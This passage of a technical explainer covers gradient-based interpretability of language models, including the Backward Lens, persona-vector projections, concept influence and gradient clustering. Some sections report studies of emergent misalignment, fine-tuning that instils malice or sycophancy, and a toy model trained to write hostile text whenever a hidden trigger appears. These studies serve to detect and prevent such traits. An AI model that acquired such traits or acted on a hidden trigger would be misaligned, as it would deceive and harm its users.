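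A gradient's rank counts even very small contributions. Katz and colleagues found that most tokens' backward vectors had a length close to zero, and that the individual rows of one gradient resembled only one or two of the prompt's vectors. A gradient of rank 6 may therefore have only one or two components that matter.

### Reading the vectors as words

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with an activation function $f$ between them:

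$$a = f(xW_1), \qquad \text{output} = aW_2$$

The input $x$ and the output have as many entries as an embedding, while $a$ has one entry per neuron and is usually four times as long. Katz and colleagues therefore describe the gradient of $W_1$ by its inputs $x_i$ and the gradient of $W_2$ by its backward vectors, since only these are the right size to compare with embeddings. GPT-2 splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens, which gives six vectors to read per matrix. Reading a matrix neuron by neuron would take 4,096 vectors in the medium-sized GPT-2.

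They turn vectors into words with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and decoding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, as if the network ended there. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Katz and colleagues set "Paris" as the new answer to the Messi prompt and read the vectors at layer 14 of GPT-2 medium. The most probable words for the input at "plays" included "football" and "golf", and those for the input at "for" included "Team". The least probable words for the backward vector at "for" included "Paris".

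The sign of the backward vector explains this. Let $D$ be the decoding matrix, with one column per token. The backward vector that enters the top of the network is

$$\delta D^{\top} = \sum_k \delta_k\, e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. As in the first section, $\delta_k$ is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. Only the target has a negative coefficient, so the vector points away from the target's embedding.

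For example, suppose the vocabulary is "Barcelona", "Paris" and "the", with embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the target is "Paris", the vector is

$$0.7\,(1, 0) - 0.9\,(0, 1) + 0.2\,(-1, 0) = (0.5, -0.9)$$

Without the normalisation, the lens scores each word by its dot product with this vector, which gives 0.5 for "Barcelona", −0.5 for "the" and −0.9 for "Paris". Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the update adds a multiple of $(-0.5, 0.9)$ to the layer's output, and "Paris" ranks first for that vector. The bottom of the lens's ranking therefore shows what training adds, and the top shows what it removes.

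The same word appears at many layers because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so the backward pass carries the top layer's vector directly to the layers below. On the largest GPT-2, the backward vector at the last token ranked the target among the least probable words at most layers. On Llama 2, with the prompt "Eddy Cue is employed by" and the new answer "BBC", the old answer "Apple" often ranked at the top. "BBC" was only the third least probable word at the last token, so the pattern is less clear than in the three-word example.

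The lens also returns words for a vector that is nearly zero, but those words are meaningless. On GPT-2, it ranks commas and "the" at the top and fragments such as "VIDIA" at the bottom, just as it does for a vector of zeros. Katz and colleagues found that scaling each vector to a fixed length before applying the lens made the target visible in more places, but without the original lengths a reader cannot tell which of those places training would change much. The longest backward vectors were at the prompt's subject in the early layers and at the last token somewhat before the middle of the network.

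### Imprint and shift

Katz and colleagues describe a gradient step on an MLP layer as having two effects, which they call "imprint" and "shift". The imprint is the change to $W_1$. The weights leading into neuron $j$ move by $-\eta\, \delta_j x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the backward vector of $W_1$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the same input comes in again, the neuron's total input is

$$x \cdot W_1[j] - \eta\, \lVert x \rVert^2\, \delta_j$$

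The update has written a copy of $x$ into the neuron. A neuron with negative $\delta_j$, whose stronger firing would have lowered the loss, now responds more strongly to inputs that resemble $x$. One with positive $\delta_j$ responds less. (The activation function can reverse this for some negative inputs, because the type used in GPT-2 does not rise everywhere.)

The shift is the change to $W_2$. Let $\delta$ now be the backward vector of the layer's output. The weights leading out of neuron $j$ move by $-\eta\, a_j \delta$, and when the neuron fires again it multiplies these weights by $a_j$ once more. Adding up over the neurons gives

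$$\text{new output} = \text{old output} - \eta\, \lVert a \rVert^2\, \delta$$

Since $\lVert a \rVert^2$ can't be negative, the output always moves along $-\delta$, towards the target's embedding. Suppose two neurons have activations 2 and −0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The outgoing weights of the first change by $-0.2\,\delta$ and those of the second by $+0.05\,\delta$. On the next pass, the first change adds $2 \times (-0.2\,\delta) = -0.4\,\delta$ to the output and the second adds $-0.5 \times 0.05\,\delta = -0.025\,\delta$, so both push it towards the target. Reading single neurons can therefore mislead, because a neuron whose outgoing weights move away from the embedding of "Paris" may still help the model answer "Paris".

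Each of the two formulas holds when only one matrix is changed and the model is given the same prompt again. The update's effect on other prompts depends on how similar their inputs are to the stored $x$.

### An edit from a single forward pass

If the main part of the $W_2$ gradient is the last token's outer product, and its backward vector is mostly the target's embedding, then a researcher can write down an approximate update without any backward pass. Katz and colleagues run the prompt forward once, record the last token's input $a_n$ to one layer's $W_2$, and apply

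$$W_2 \leftarrow W_2 + \eta\, a_n^{\top} e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the new answer. They tested this on 1,000 CounterFact edits to the largest GPT-2, one edit at a time, against three published editing methods that also change only $W_2$ matrices: ROME, MEMIT and MEND. In the table, the first three columns show percentages of correct answers. Neighbouring prompts are ones on similar subjects that the edit ought to leave alone. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

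| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning the MLP of layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| Forward-pass edit (layer 35) | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

The forward-pass edit matched ROME on the edited prompt but did far worse on paraphrases. It also made the model lose almost half of its correct answers on neighbouring prompts. Its scores on all three kinds of prompt are close to those of fine-tuning the same layer, as expected if the formula approximates the real gradient. ROME's high perplexity has a standard deviation of 786, so a few very damaging edits probably account for it.

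The comparison gives the forward-pass edit an advantage, because Katz and colleagues chose its layer and learning rate based on its results on the same benchmark. They present the edit as a case study and don't recommend it as an editing method. They also warn that such scores may not distinguish changing what a model knows from merely pushing its output towards one word.

### Limits of the Backward Lens

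The analysis covers one plain gradient step on one prompt, whereas fine-tuning normally involves many prompts and many steps. With Adam's rescaling, the update is no longer a sum of $n$ outer products and its rank can be higher. The lens treats the embeddings as fixed, but a model trained from scratch changes them during training. Katz and colleagues left out the attention layers because they held that models mainly store facts in MLP layers, though they acknowledged that attention may store some too. The derivations also ignore the normalisation between layers.

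Early layers are the other weak point, because the logit lens assumes that a layer already represents a concept with the same direction as the output does. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that the lens can be unreliable for activations in some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, particularly in the earlier layers. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether gradients in early layers use the same directions as the output or need to be translated first.

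Newer lenses translate activations before decoding them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the J-lens, which does this by multiplying a layer's activation by a matrix. Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per output dimension for each prompt, but it only has to be done once per model. The vector that a gradient step adds to a layer's output is a change in activations, so the same matrix could in principle translate it. That would help show whether early-layer updates have no readable content or the logit lens translates them badly.

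### Trait directions

Words are a poor vocabulary for behaviour. No single token stands for flattering the user, for example. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to represent such traits as directions in a model's activations. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, summarise how to build one:

1. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once with a prompt that tells it to show the trait and once with a prompt that tells it to do the opposite.
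2. A second model acts as judge and discards the answers that don't fit their prompt.
3. The model under study reads both sets of answers. Researchers average its activations over the tokens of each set, layer by layer, and subtract the second average from the first.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three uses for these vectors, all of which work on activations. Projecting the activation at the last token of a prompt onto the vector predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. Comparing a training example's activations with the model's own along the vector flags examples likely to instil the trait. Adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning makes the model less likely to learn the trait.

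*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses similar directions to monitor a training run for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. The method projects the average change in activations since the start of fine-tuning onto seven trait directions. This change is the accumulated result of many gradient steps. A classifier trained on the seven resulting numbers missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints. Monitoring only the size of the change missed 24% of them, so most of the useful information was in its direction.

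*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) projects the change in the model's output log-probabilities, rather than activations or gradients, onto a fixed vector. It adds a penalty to the loss when the projection leaves a chosen range.

### Projecting the gradient onto a trait

An activation projection measures how strongly a text expresses a trait. Grant and colleagues project the gradient to measure whether training on the text would strengthen it. They take the slope of the loss with respect to the residual stream $h$, which is the backward vector at that point, and compute its cosine with the persona vector $v$:

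$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

The minus sign makes $C$ positive when gradient descent would move the activation towards the trait. If one adds $\epsilon v$ to the activation at every token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v$$

A projection towards the trait therefore means that the model would predict the text better with slightly more of the trait in its activations.

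Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written to be malicious. At the start of training, $C$ averaged 0.0122 along the "evil" vector and about zero along a random direction. In the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.017. A value of 0.0122 would therefore be indistinguishable from chance at a single token, and is informative only as an average over many tokens.

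They then added the "evil" vector to the activations, which is the preventative use of persona vectors. With a strength of 2, $C$ fell to −0.0214. The vector supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, and the gradient opposed it. A GPT-4.1-mini judge scored the trained models for malice from 0 to 100, giving the undefended model about 92 and the one trained with the vector about 33.

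To test whether the gradient component along a direction causes the trait, Grant and colleagues altered that component during one epoch (one pass through the data). At every layer and token, they either removed it or forced it to push towards or away from the trait. The table shows the resulting malice scores.

| Training data | Direction altered | Unaltered | Forced away | Forced towards | Removed |
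|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | "Evil" vector | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Normal | "Evil" vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

A steady push along the vector can create or prevent the trait. Removing the component made almost no difference, however, so the model must also learn malice through the rest of the gradient. The imprint mechanism suggests one way this could happen. With the component removed, a layer's output weights do not change along $v$, but changes to its input weights still affect which neurons fire, and some of those neurons may already write along $v$. Amplifying the component also cut the judge's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and continuing either push beyond one epoch ruined the model's output.

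*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a direction linked to emergent misalignment. After two epochs, 0.024% of answers were misaligned when the direction was projected out during training, compared with 25.3% in an ordinary fine-tune. Two variants that projected it out of the weights produced as much misalignment as no filtering. The result depended on whether the direction could still appear in the activations.

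The cosine did correctly predict which vectors protect against which traits. Before any fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues found that adding the "evil" vector turned the gradient against both malice and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector turned it only against sycophancy. After fine-tuning on sycophantic data, the "evil" vector at a strength of 5 reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. After fine-tuning on malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength reduced malice only from 91.7 to 81.4.

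The starting gradient takes little compute to check, but in the same experiments its sign didn't always predict what the model learned. For sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B, $C$ was slightly negative (−0.0013) before training, yet ordinary fine-tuning still raised sycophancy to 94.1. On a smaller Qwen3 model, the gradient for hallucination (making up facts) also pointed away from the trait at first, but undefended training raised the score to 99.2. A vector that strongly reversed the gradient for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B reduced the trait only from 99.3 to 86.0. This may be partly because the gradient changes quickly. In the undefended malicious run, $C$ fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait.

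### Influence scores with a concept as the query

An influence function, as the previous section explained, estimates how the loss on one text would change if a training example counted slightly more. A search of this kind tends to return examples that share words with the query text. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the query with the activation of a concept, $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, where $v$ is a direction such as a persona vector or an SAE feature and $a(x)$ is the activation on a test prompt. The influence of a training example $z$ is then

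$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $H$ for the curvature, which they approximate with EKFAC. (They write the formula without the minus sign, which only reverses the order of the scores.) The first factor is the direction in weight space that most increases the concept's activation. The score is thus a projection of the training example's gradient onto a direction that comes from a named concept. In image recognition, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had already traced the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, back to training images.

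Computing a gradient for every training example is slow, and Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper scores in four steps:

1. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which drops the correction for curvature. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^{\top} M \delta$, where $\delta$ is the backward vector of the training example at the concept's layer. The matrix $M$ describes how weight changes that alter the activations on the training example carry over to the test prompt.
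2. Replace $M$ with the identity as well. The score is now $-v \cdot \delta$, the projection of the backward vector onto the concept, and its sign agrees with that of $C$ at each token.
3. Replace $-\delta$ with the activations on the training answer minus those on the answer the model would have given itself. This is the projection difference from the work on persona vectors.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The remaining score, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, is the projection of the training example's activations onto the concept.

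The first two scores use gradients and the last two use activations. Step 3 has the weakest justification, which is that a large gradient indicates a large gap between the two sets of activations. The activations at a layer depend only on the layers below it, but the backward vector also depends on the layers above, so the activations and the backward vector can point in quite different directions.

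Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They ranked the examples by each score, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had a judge rate its malice. On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Vector Filter and the projection difference were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour the judge rates. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely. The activations on a wrong solution show little sign of malice, but its gradient may still push the weights towards malice.

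Vector Filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 1,170 for Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate curvature. It was also the most effective method on a dataset of real conversations. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions as fine-tuning on the whole dataset, 67, and a malice score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. The unmodified model scored 0.5 for malice, so fine-tuning on the whole dataset had added less than two points on a 100-point scale, which left little for any of the methods to remove.

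### Sparse autoencoder features as fixed directions

A pretrained SAE provides thousands of directions at once, usually already labelled. Kowal and colleagues used one to group training examples by the features active on them, then added up the gradient-based influence scores within each group. For a test prompt about revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highest.

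They also used learned features as queries, in a small story-writing model trained to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They trained several crosscoders (sparse dictionaries that cover several layers at once) on the model before and after this training and selected the features whose directions had changed most. Influence scores for these features separated the examples that taught the hostile behaviour from harmless ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger, so it removes some of the need to choose a concept in advance, though this was shown only in a toy model.

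*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) projects gradients onto a chosen feature throughout training. It splits the gradient into three parts, based on the route by which the loss reaches the weights, and measures how far each part pushes the weights towards representing the feature. Over the whole run, these pushes add up to the total change in the feature's representation. To account for Adam, it keeps a separate momentum average for each part, which works because these averages add up to the momentum of the full gradient.

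*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes a small change to the weights, measures how the activations at one layer change, and projects that activation change to get the changes in 75 SAE features related to refusing requests. The projection counts only features that were already active, because an SAE's encoder has a slope of zero for the others. It therefore misses any features that the weight change would switch on, which may be the most interesting ones.

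In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do the projection without changing any weights. They run a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and use statistical tests to find the SAE features that distinguish the two. These features are hypotheses about what training on the preferences would teach. With this method, they found that training on a widely used open dataset makes a model easier to talk into unsafe answers.

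### When the chosen direction is the wrong one

A fixed set of directions may contain none that fits the data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on false facts and projected the activations of each training set onto eight trait directions. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets on all seven facts. That result is ambiguous, because the prompt used to write one of the sets instructed the model to assert the claim and never qualify it, which is itself a compliant stance. The method cannot flag a dataset whose problem lies outside the eight traits.

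A correctly labeled direction may also be wrong for the model it is applied to. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Removing this direction from the same base model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment, whereas removing a direction extracted from the medical model itself reduced it.

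Directions also change during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait directions at successive stages of pretraining and found that they stabilised only near the end. Projecting early gradients onto a direction from the finished model may therefore measure a trait that the early model represents differently. Extracting the direction again at each checkpoint avoids this, but requires running the model on both sets of answers every time.

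## Finding directions by principal components and clustering

Researchers who don't know in advance which directions to measure can look for them in the gradients. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of gradients varies most. Clustering sorts examples into groups with similar gradients and uses each group's average gradient as a direction. Neither method labels the directions it finds, so someone still has to read the examples that score highest on each one and decide what they share.

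### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from a table $G$ with one gradient in each of its $N$ rows, scaled in one of the ways the second section described. The first component is the unit vector along which the rows have the largest total squared projection:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \lVert G v \rVert^2$$

Each later component solves the same problem among vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds all the components at once by writing $G = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are the components, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds their sizes $\sigma_k$. Component $k$ accounts for a share $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ of the total.

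When there are far more weights than examples, working with $GG^{\top}$, the $N \times N$ table of dot products between gradients, takes less memory. For the 5,000 documents in Rosser's experiment, this table takes 100 MB, while the gradients take 44 GB. Each of its eigenvectors $u_k$ gives a component, $v_k = G^{\top} u_k / \sigma_k$, which is a weighted sum of the documents' gradients.

Suppose three documents teach arithmetic and have the gradient $(1, 0)$, and three teach French and have the gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first principal component is $(0.89, 0.45)$, which lies halfway between them and accounts for 80% of the gradients' total squared length. The second is $(0.45, -0.89)$, along which arithmetic scores 0.45 and French −0.45. The first component represents what the two skills have in common and the second how they differ, so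 neither matches a single skill. PCA cannot return both skill directions, because its components must be perpendicular.

Textbook PCA first subtracts the average gradient from every row, which removes the shared part. Only the contrast between arithmetic and French remains, so it accounts for all of the variation. This helps separate documents, but it hides what the model learns from the dataset as a whole. The researcher also chooses how many components to keep, often enough to reach a set share of the total, such as 90%. A component's sign is arbitrary, so it is worth reading the documents at both ends.

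### Clustering by cosine similarity

The commonest clustering method, k-means, works on gradients as follows:

1. Scale every gradient to length one, so that cosine similarity decides which are alike.
2. Choose a number of groups $K$ and a starting direction, or centroid, for each.
3. Assign every gradient to the centroid with which it has the highest cosine similarity.
4. Replace each centroid with the average of the gradients assigned to it, and repeat from step 3 until the groups stop changing.

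On the six documents above, clustering with $K = 2$ and sensible starting points gives the centroids $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which match the directions of the two skills. Centroids can point in any direction, so the overlap between the skills doesn't prevent clustering from finding them here.

The result depends on the number of groups $K$, which is often chosen using the silhouette score. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, which is close to 1 for an example well inside its group and negative for one that is closer, on average, to another group. A high average score shows that the groups are well separated, but the examples in a group may still have nothing in common that a person can identify.

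Spectral clustering is an alternative that needs only the table of similarities. It treats the examples as a network in which more similar examples have stronger links, and uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to place strongly linked examples close together. K-means then groups the examples by their new positions. This can find groups whose members form a chain of similar examples without all resembling a single average.

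### Quanta discovery

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used spectral clustering to look for a language model's basic skills. They proposed that networks learn in discrete units called quanta, and that larger networks learn more of them, starting with those that are useful most often. Each quantum is an indivisible module that a network has either learned or not, such as one that retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm.

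The proposal was meant to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though single abilities can appear suddenly. If the $k$-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then a model that has learned the first $n$ still loses on all the others, and the excess loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{k > n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

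This is a power law, the shape researchers see when they plot loss against model size. It held in Michaud and colleagues' toy dataset of 500 subtasks, where each subtask's loss dropped suddenly but the average loss fell smoothly.

To find quanta in a real model, they took the smallest of the Pythia language models, with 19 million weights outside its embeddings. From the test portion of the Pile, a large text collection, they chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because such tokens were very common and clustered badly. For each remaining token they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention and MLP weights, scaled it to length one, and compared every pair by angular similarity:

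$$1 - \frac{\arccos(\text{cosine similarity})}{\pi}$$

The similarity score is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Spectral clustering then sorted the tokens into 400 groups. The reasoning was that if a model uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, their gradients should both be large and similar on that module's weights.

One group consisted of various numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Most groups involved predicting the same token every time, though usually for a coherent reason. On a model trained on simple children's stories, the same procedure found a group for "time" after "Once upon a", one for the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", and one for the quotation mark that begins a character's speech. A more abstract group contained nouns that had already appeared in the story.

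Michaud and colleagues report that many, but not all, of the groups were coherent. They describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable, and computing the similarity table for 10,000 tokens took a few hours even on their smallest model. They were also unsure of their main assumption, that everything a model learns is discrete. Sudden drops in the loss on a single token might come from random variation between training runs, since they had only one run at each model size.

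The group sizes partly test the theory. Based on how loss fell across the Pythia models, the theory predicts that group size falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the toy dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same procedure gave about −1.1, so the agreement on Pythia is weak support for the theory. Clustering returns 400 groups whether or not the gradients fall into natural groups, so finding groups doesn't test discreteness.

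### Clusters as a way to divide training data

Others have used gradient clusters to improve training and judged them by the accuracy of the resulting models. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate examples that push the weights in conflicting directions. They first train a rank-32 LoRA adapter on 5% of the data, so that the gradients reflect the kind of text the model will see. They then compute LoRA gradients for a small validation set, keep enough SVD components to cover between 80% and 95% of the variation, and run k-means on the result, choosing the number of clusters $K$ with the best silhouette score.

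Sridharan and colleagues then refine these initial centroids by going through the full dataset in batches. They assign each gradient to its nearest centroid and gradually move each centroid towards the average of its most recent members, so they never have to store all the gradients at once. Finally, they train a separate copy of the adapter, an "expert", on each group, and a small text classifier that picks an expert for each new prompt.

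The table compares this method with ELREA, an earlier method that also clusters gradients but compresses each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection and combines the answers of several experts. The scores are percentages of correct answers with Llama 2 7B. Data Mix combines finance, stories, code and mathematics, and the other two columns are mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Data Mix | GSM8K | MATH |
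|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Experts on random groups | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| Experts on groups with similar text embeddings | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| ELREA | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| GradientSpace | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Grouping by gradient beat grouping by text, most clearly on MATH. Sridharan and colleagues attribute their method's lead over ELREA to keeping the full gradients, but the two methods also choose and combine experts differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

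On Data Mix the procedure found seven groups, and Sridharan and colleagues listed the most distinctive words in each. One group has "stock", "tax" and "loan", another has "Lily", "happy" and "once", and a third has Python keywords. Another mixes "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", which they read as a skill shared by code and finance. They didn't ask anyone to name the groups or check whether readers would agree. Several of the groups may have a simpler explanation, because Kim and colleagues found that gradients cluster by answer format, and stories, Python and typeset formulas are formatted differently.

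The groups were also easy to predict from text. Comparing a prompt's embedding with the average embedding of each expert's data picked the right expert 95.1% of the time, and the trained classifier reached 99.4%. But in a separate test on 500 pairs of sentences, text similarity was a poor predictor of gradient similarity. These results are compatible if the clusters follow broad differences between kinds of text, while the sentence pairs differ only in finer ways.

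Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, use clusters to make a model's attempts at a problem more varied. A fine-tuned model tends to repeat one strategy, so if that strategy fails, further attempts fail too. Wu et al. therefore divide the training data by strategy, train a separate model or prompt prefix on each part, and split the attempts evenly between them.

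One experiment tested whether gradients could be used to divide training data into groups, using solutions to mathematics problems written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The gradient of each solution was computed on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights and compressed by random projection, and the results were clustered. The clusters matched the model that wrote each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%, a measure that combines the purity and completeness of the groups. Training with the cluster labels worked almost as well as training with the true labels.

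Rosser cites the 98.7% as evidence that clustering recovers "functional groupings", a broader claim than the experiment supports. The groups were two authors, who may differ in wording and layout as well as reasoning. NuminaMath has no such labels, and Wu and colleagues did not clearly know which strategies it contained. They judged the clusters by how often the trained models solved a problem within a given number of attempts, and reported gains of up to 10% over standard fine-tuning. In an earlier experiment on a number puzzle, splitting the data at random sometimes helped too, though less than splitting by strategy. They did not test random splits on NuminaMath, so some of the gain there may come simply from having several models or prefixes.

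*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) applies a related idea inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The training objective rewards sending inputs with compatible gradients to the same expert. This improved accuracy on English text classification.

### Examples that use two skills

All of these clusterings put each example in exactly one group. Consider an arithmetic problem written in French, whose gradient, the sum of the two earlier directions scaled to length one, is $(0.89, 0.45)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with both the arithmetic and French centroids. If k-means assigns it to the arithmetic group, that centroid moves from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.97, 0.11)$ and now includes some of the French direction, while the French group is missing a relevant example. A third group for French arithmetic would fix this case, but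 twenty skills would need 190 such groups for the pairs alone.

Michaud and colleagues recognised the difficulty and described it with terms from genetics. A token is monogenic if one quantum determines how well the model predicts it, and polygenic if several do. When they followed single tokens across model sizes, the loss typically improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic. Their clustering still assumes that every token is monogenic, which they call likely unrealistic. This is one reason they kept only tokens that the model predicted confidently.

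### Factoring per-example Fisher matrices

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, let each example have several components. They point out that the filter on confident tokens biases clustering towards simple linguistic behaviour, and that the gradient for one token misses whatever influenced the model's other candidate answers. (The results below come from a later revision of the work, which used SmolLM2, a family of small language models from 2024.)

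Instead of a gradient, they start from the Fisher matrix that the second section used to measure curvature, but they compute it for one example $x$ at a time. This matrix, $F(x)$, takes in every answer the model might give and measures how much a small change $\delta$ in the weights would alter the model's predictions on that example:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\theta + \delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F(x)\, \delta$$

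The KL divergence on the left measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model doesn't use some part of the weights for an example, changing that part doesn't affect its prediction, so the matrix is zero in those directions.

The factorisation approximates every example's matrix as a weighted sum of shared components:

$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, h_j h_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0$$

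Each $h_j$ is a direction in weight space, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of component $j$ in example $i$. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. The strengths can't be negative, so components can be added but not subtracted. The French arithmetic problem could have a strength of 0.5 on both skills.

The full matrices would be too large to store, so Matena and Raffel store a short list of vectors for each example and compress those by random projection, usually to 16,192 numbers. They scale every matrix to the same norm, adjust the directions for 1,000 steps, then alternate between updating weights and directions for another 3,000. They also ran a variant that takes less compute and uses only the gradient of the model's predicted answer. This gives each example a matrix of rank 1, which a sum of several different components can only approximate.

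One experiment decomposed the gradients of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, on four tasks. On Yahoo Answers, the highest-weighted examples of one component were all questions about how to lose weight fast. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one component grouped questions about the year a famous person died, and on film reviews, another grouped mildly disappointed remarks such as "falls somewhat short".

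Two people judged each group of top examples without help from the method, and Gemini 3 judged them too. The people found a theme, or a possible one, in 78% of the components for Yahoo Answers and 90% for TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of randomly chosen groups. This is direct evidence that readers can recognise the components, though it covers only each component's strongest examples. GradientSpace and Mode-Conditioning did not test whether readers could recognise theirs.

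To look for multiple influences on one prediction, they searched for components whose top 16 examples all had the same correct label but not the same predicted label. Such a component seems to carry information relevant to the task that other components sometimes override. On film reviews, 15% of the components were of this kind, compared with none of the gradient clusters. On the three classification tasks, nearly all the gradient clusters grouped examples with the same prediction. The variant that needs less compute used the same gradients as the clustering, and 14.6% of its components were of this kind, so on a task with two labels the gain came mostly from allowing several components per example. With 151 labels, the share was 20.5% for the full method but 1.8% for the variant, whose gradients come from one answer and contain little information about the other 150.

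### Changing the weights along a component

Matena and Raffel also moved the weights along single components. The components are in the compressed space, so they had to recover a full set of weight changes from each one. They first removed the component's overlap with other components, except those very similar to it. They then used compressed sensing, which looks for a vector with few large entries that would give the observed values after projection.

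They then shifted the weights by a fixed amount in each direction and measured how much the predictions changed on the component's top 16 examples and on random examples. The table shows the ratio between the two, averaged over many components and using whichever sign gave the larger ratio.

| Method | Film reviews | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 (user requests) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher factorisation | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
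| Same factorisation on one gradient | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| K-means on gradients | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD on gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The factorised components affected their own examples most selectively. Matena and Raffel suggest that cluster centroids did worse because they contain traces of other skills, as in the French arithmetic example, and that SVD captures broad patterns. In the factorised cases, the top examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices on average than other examples, so they were not simply more fragile.

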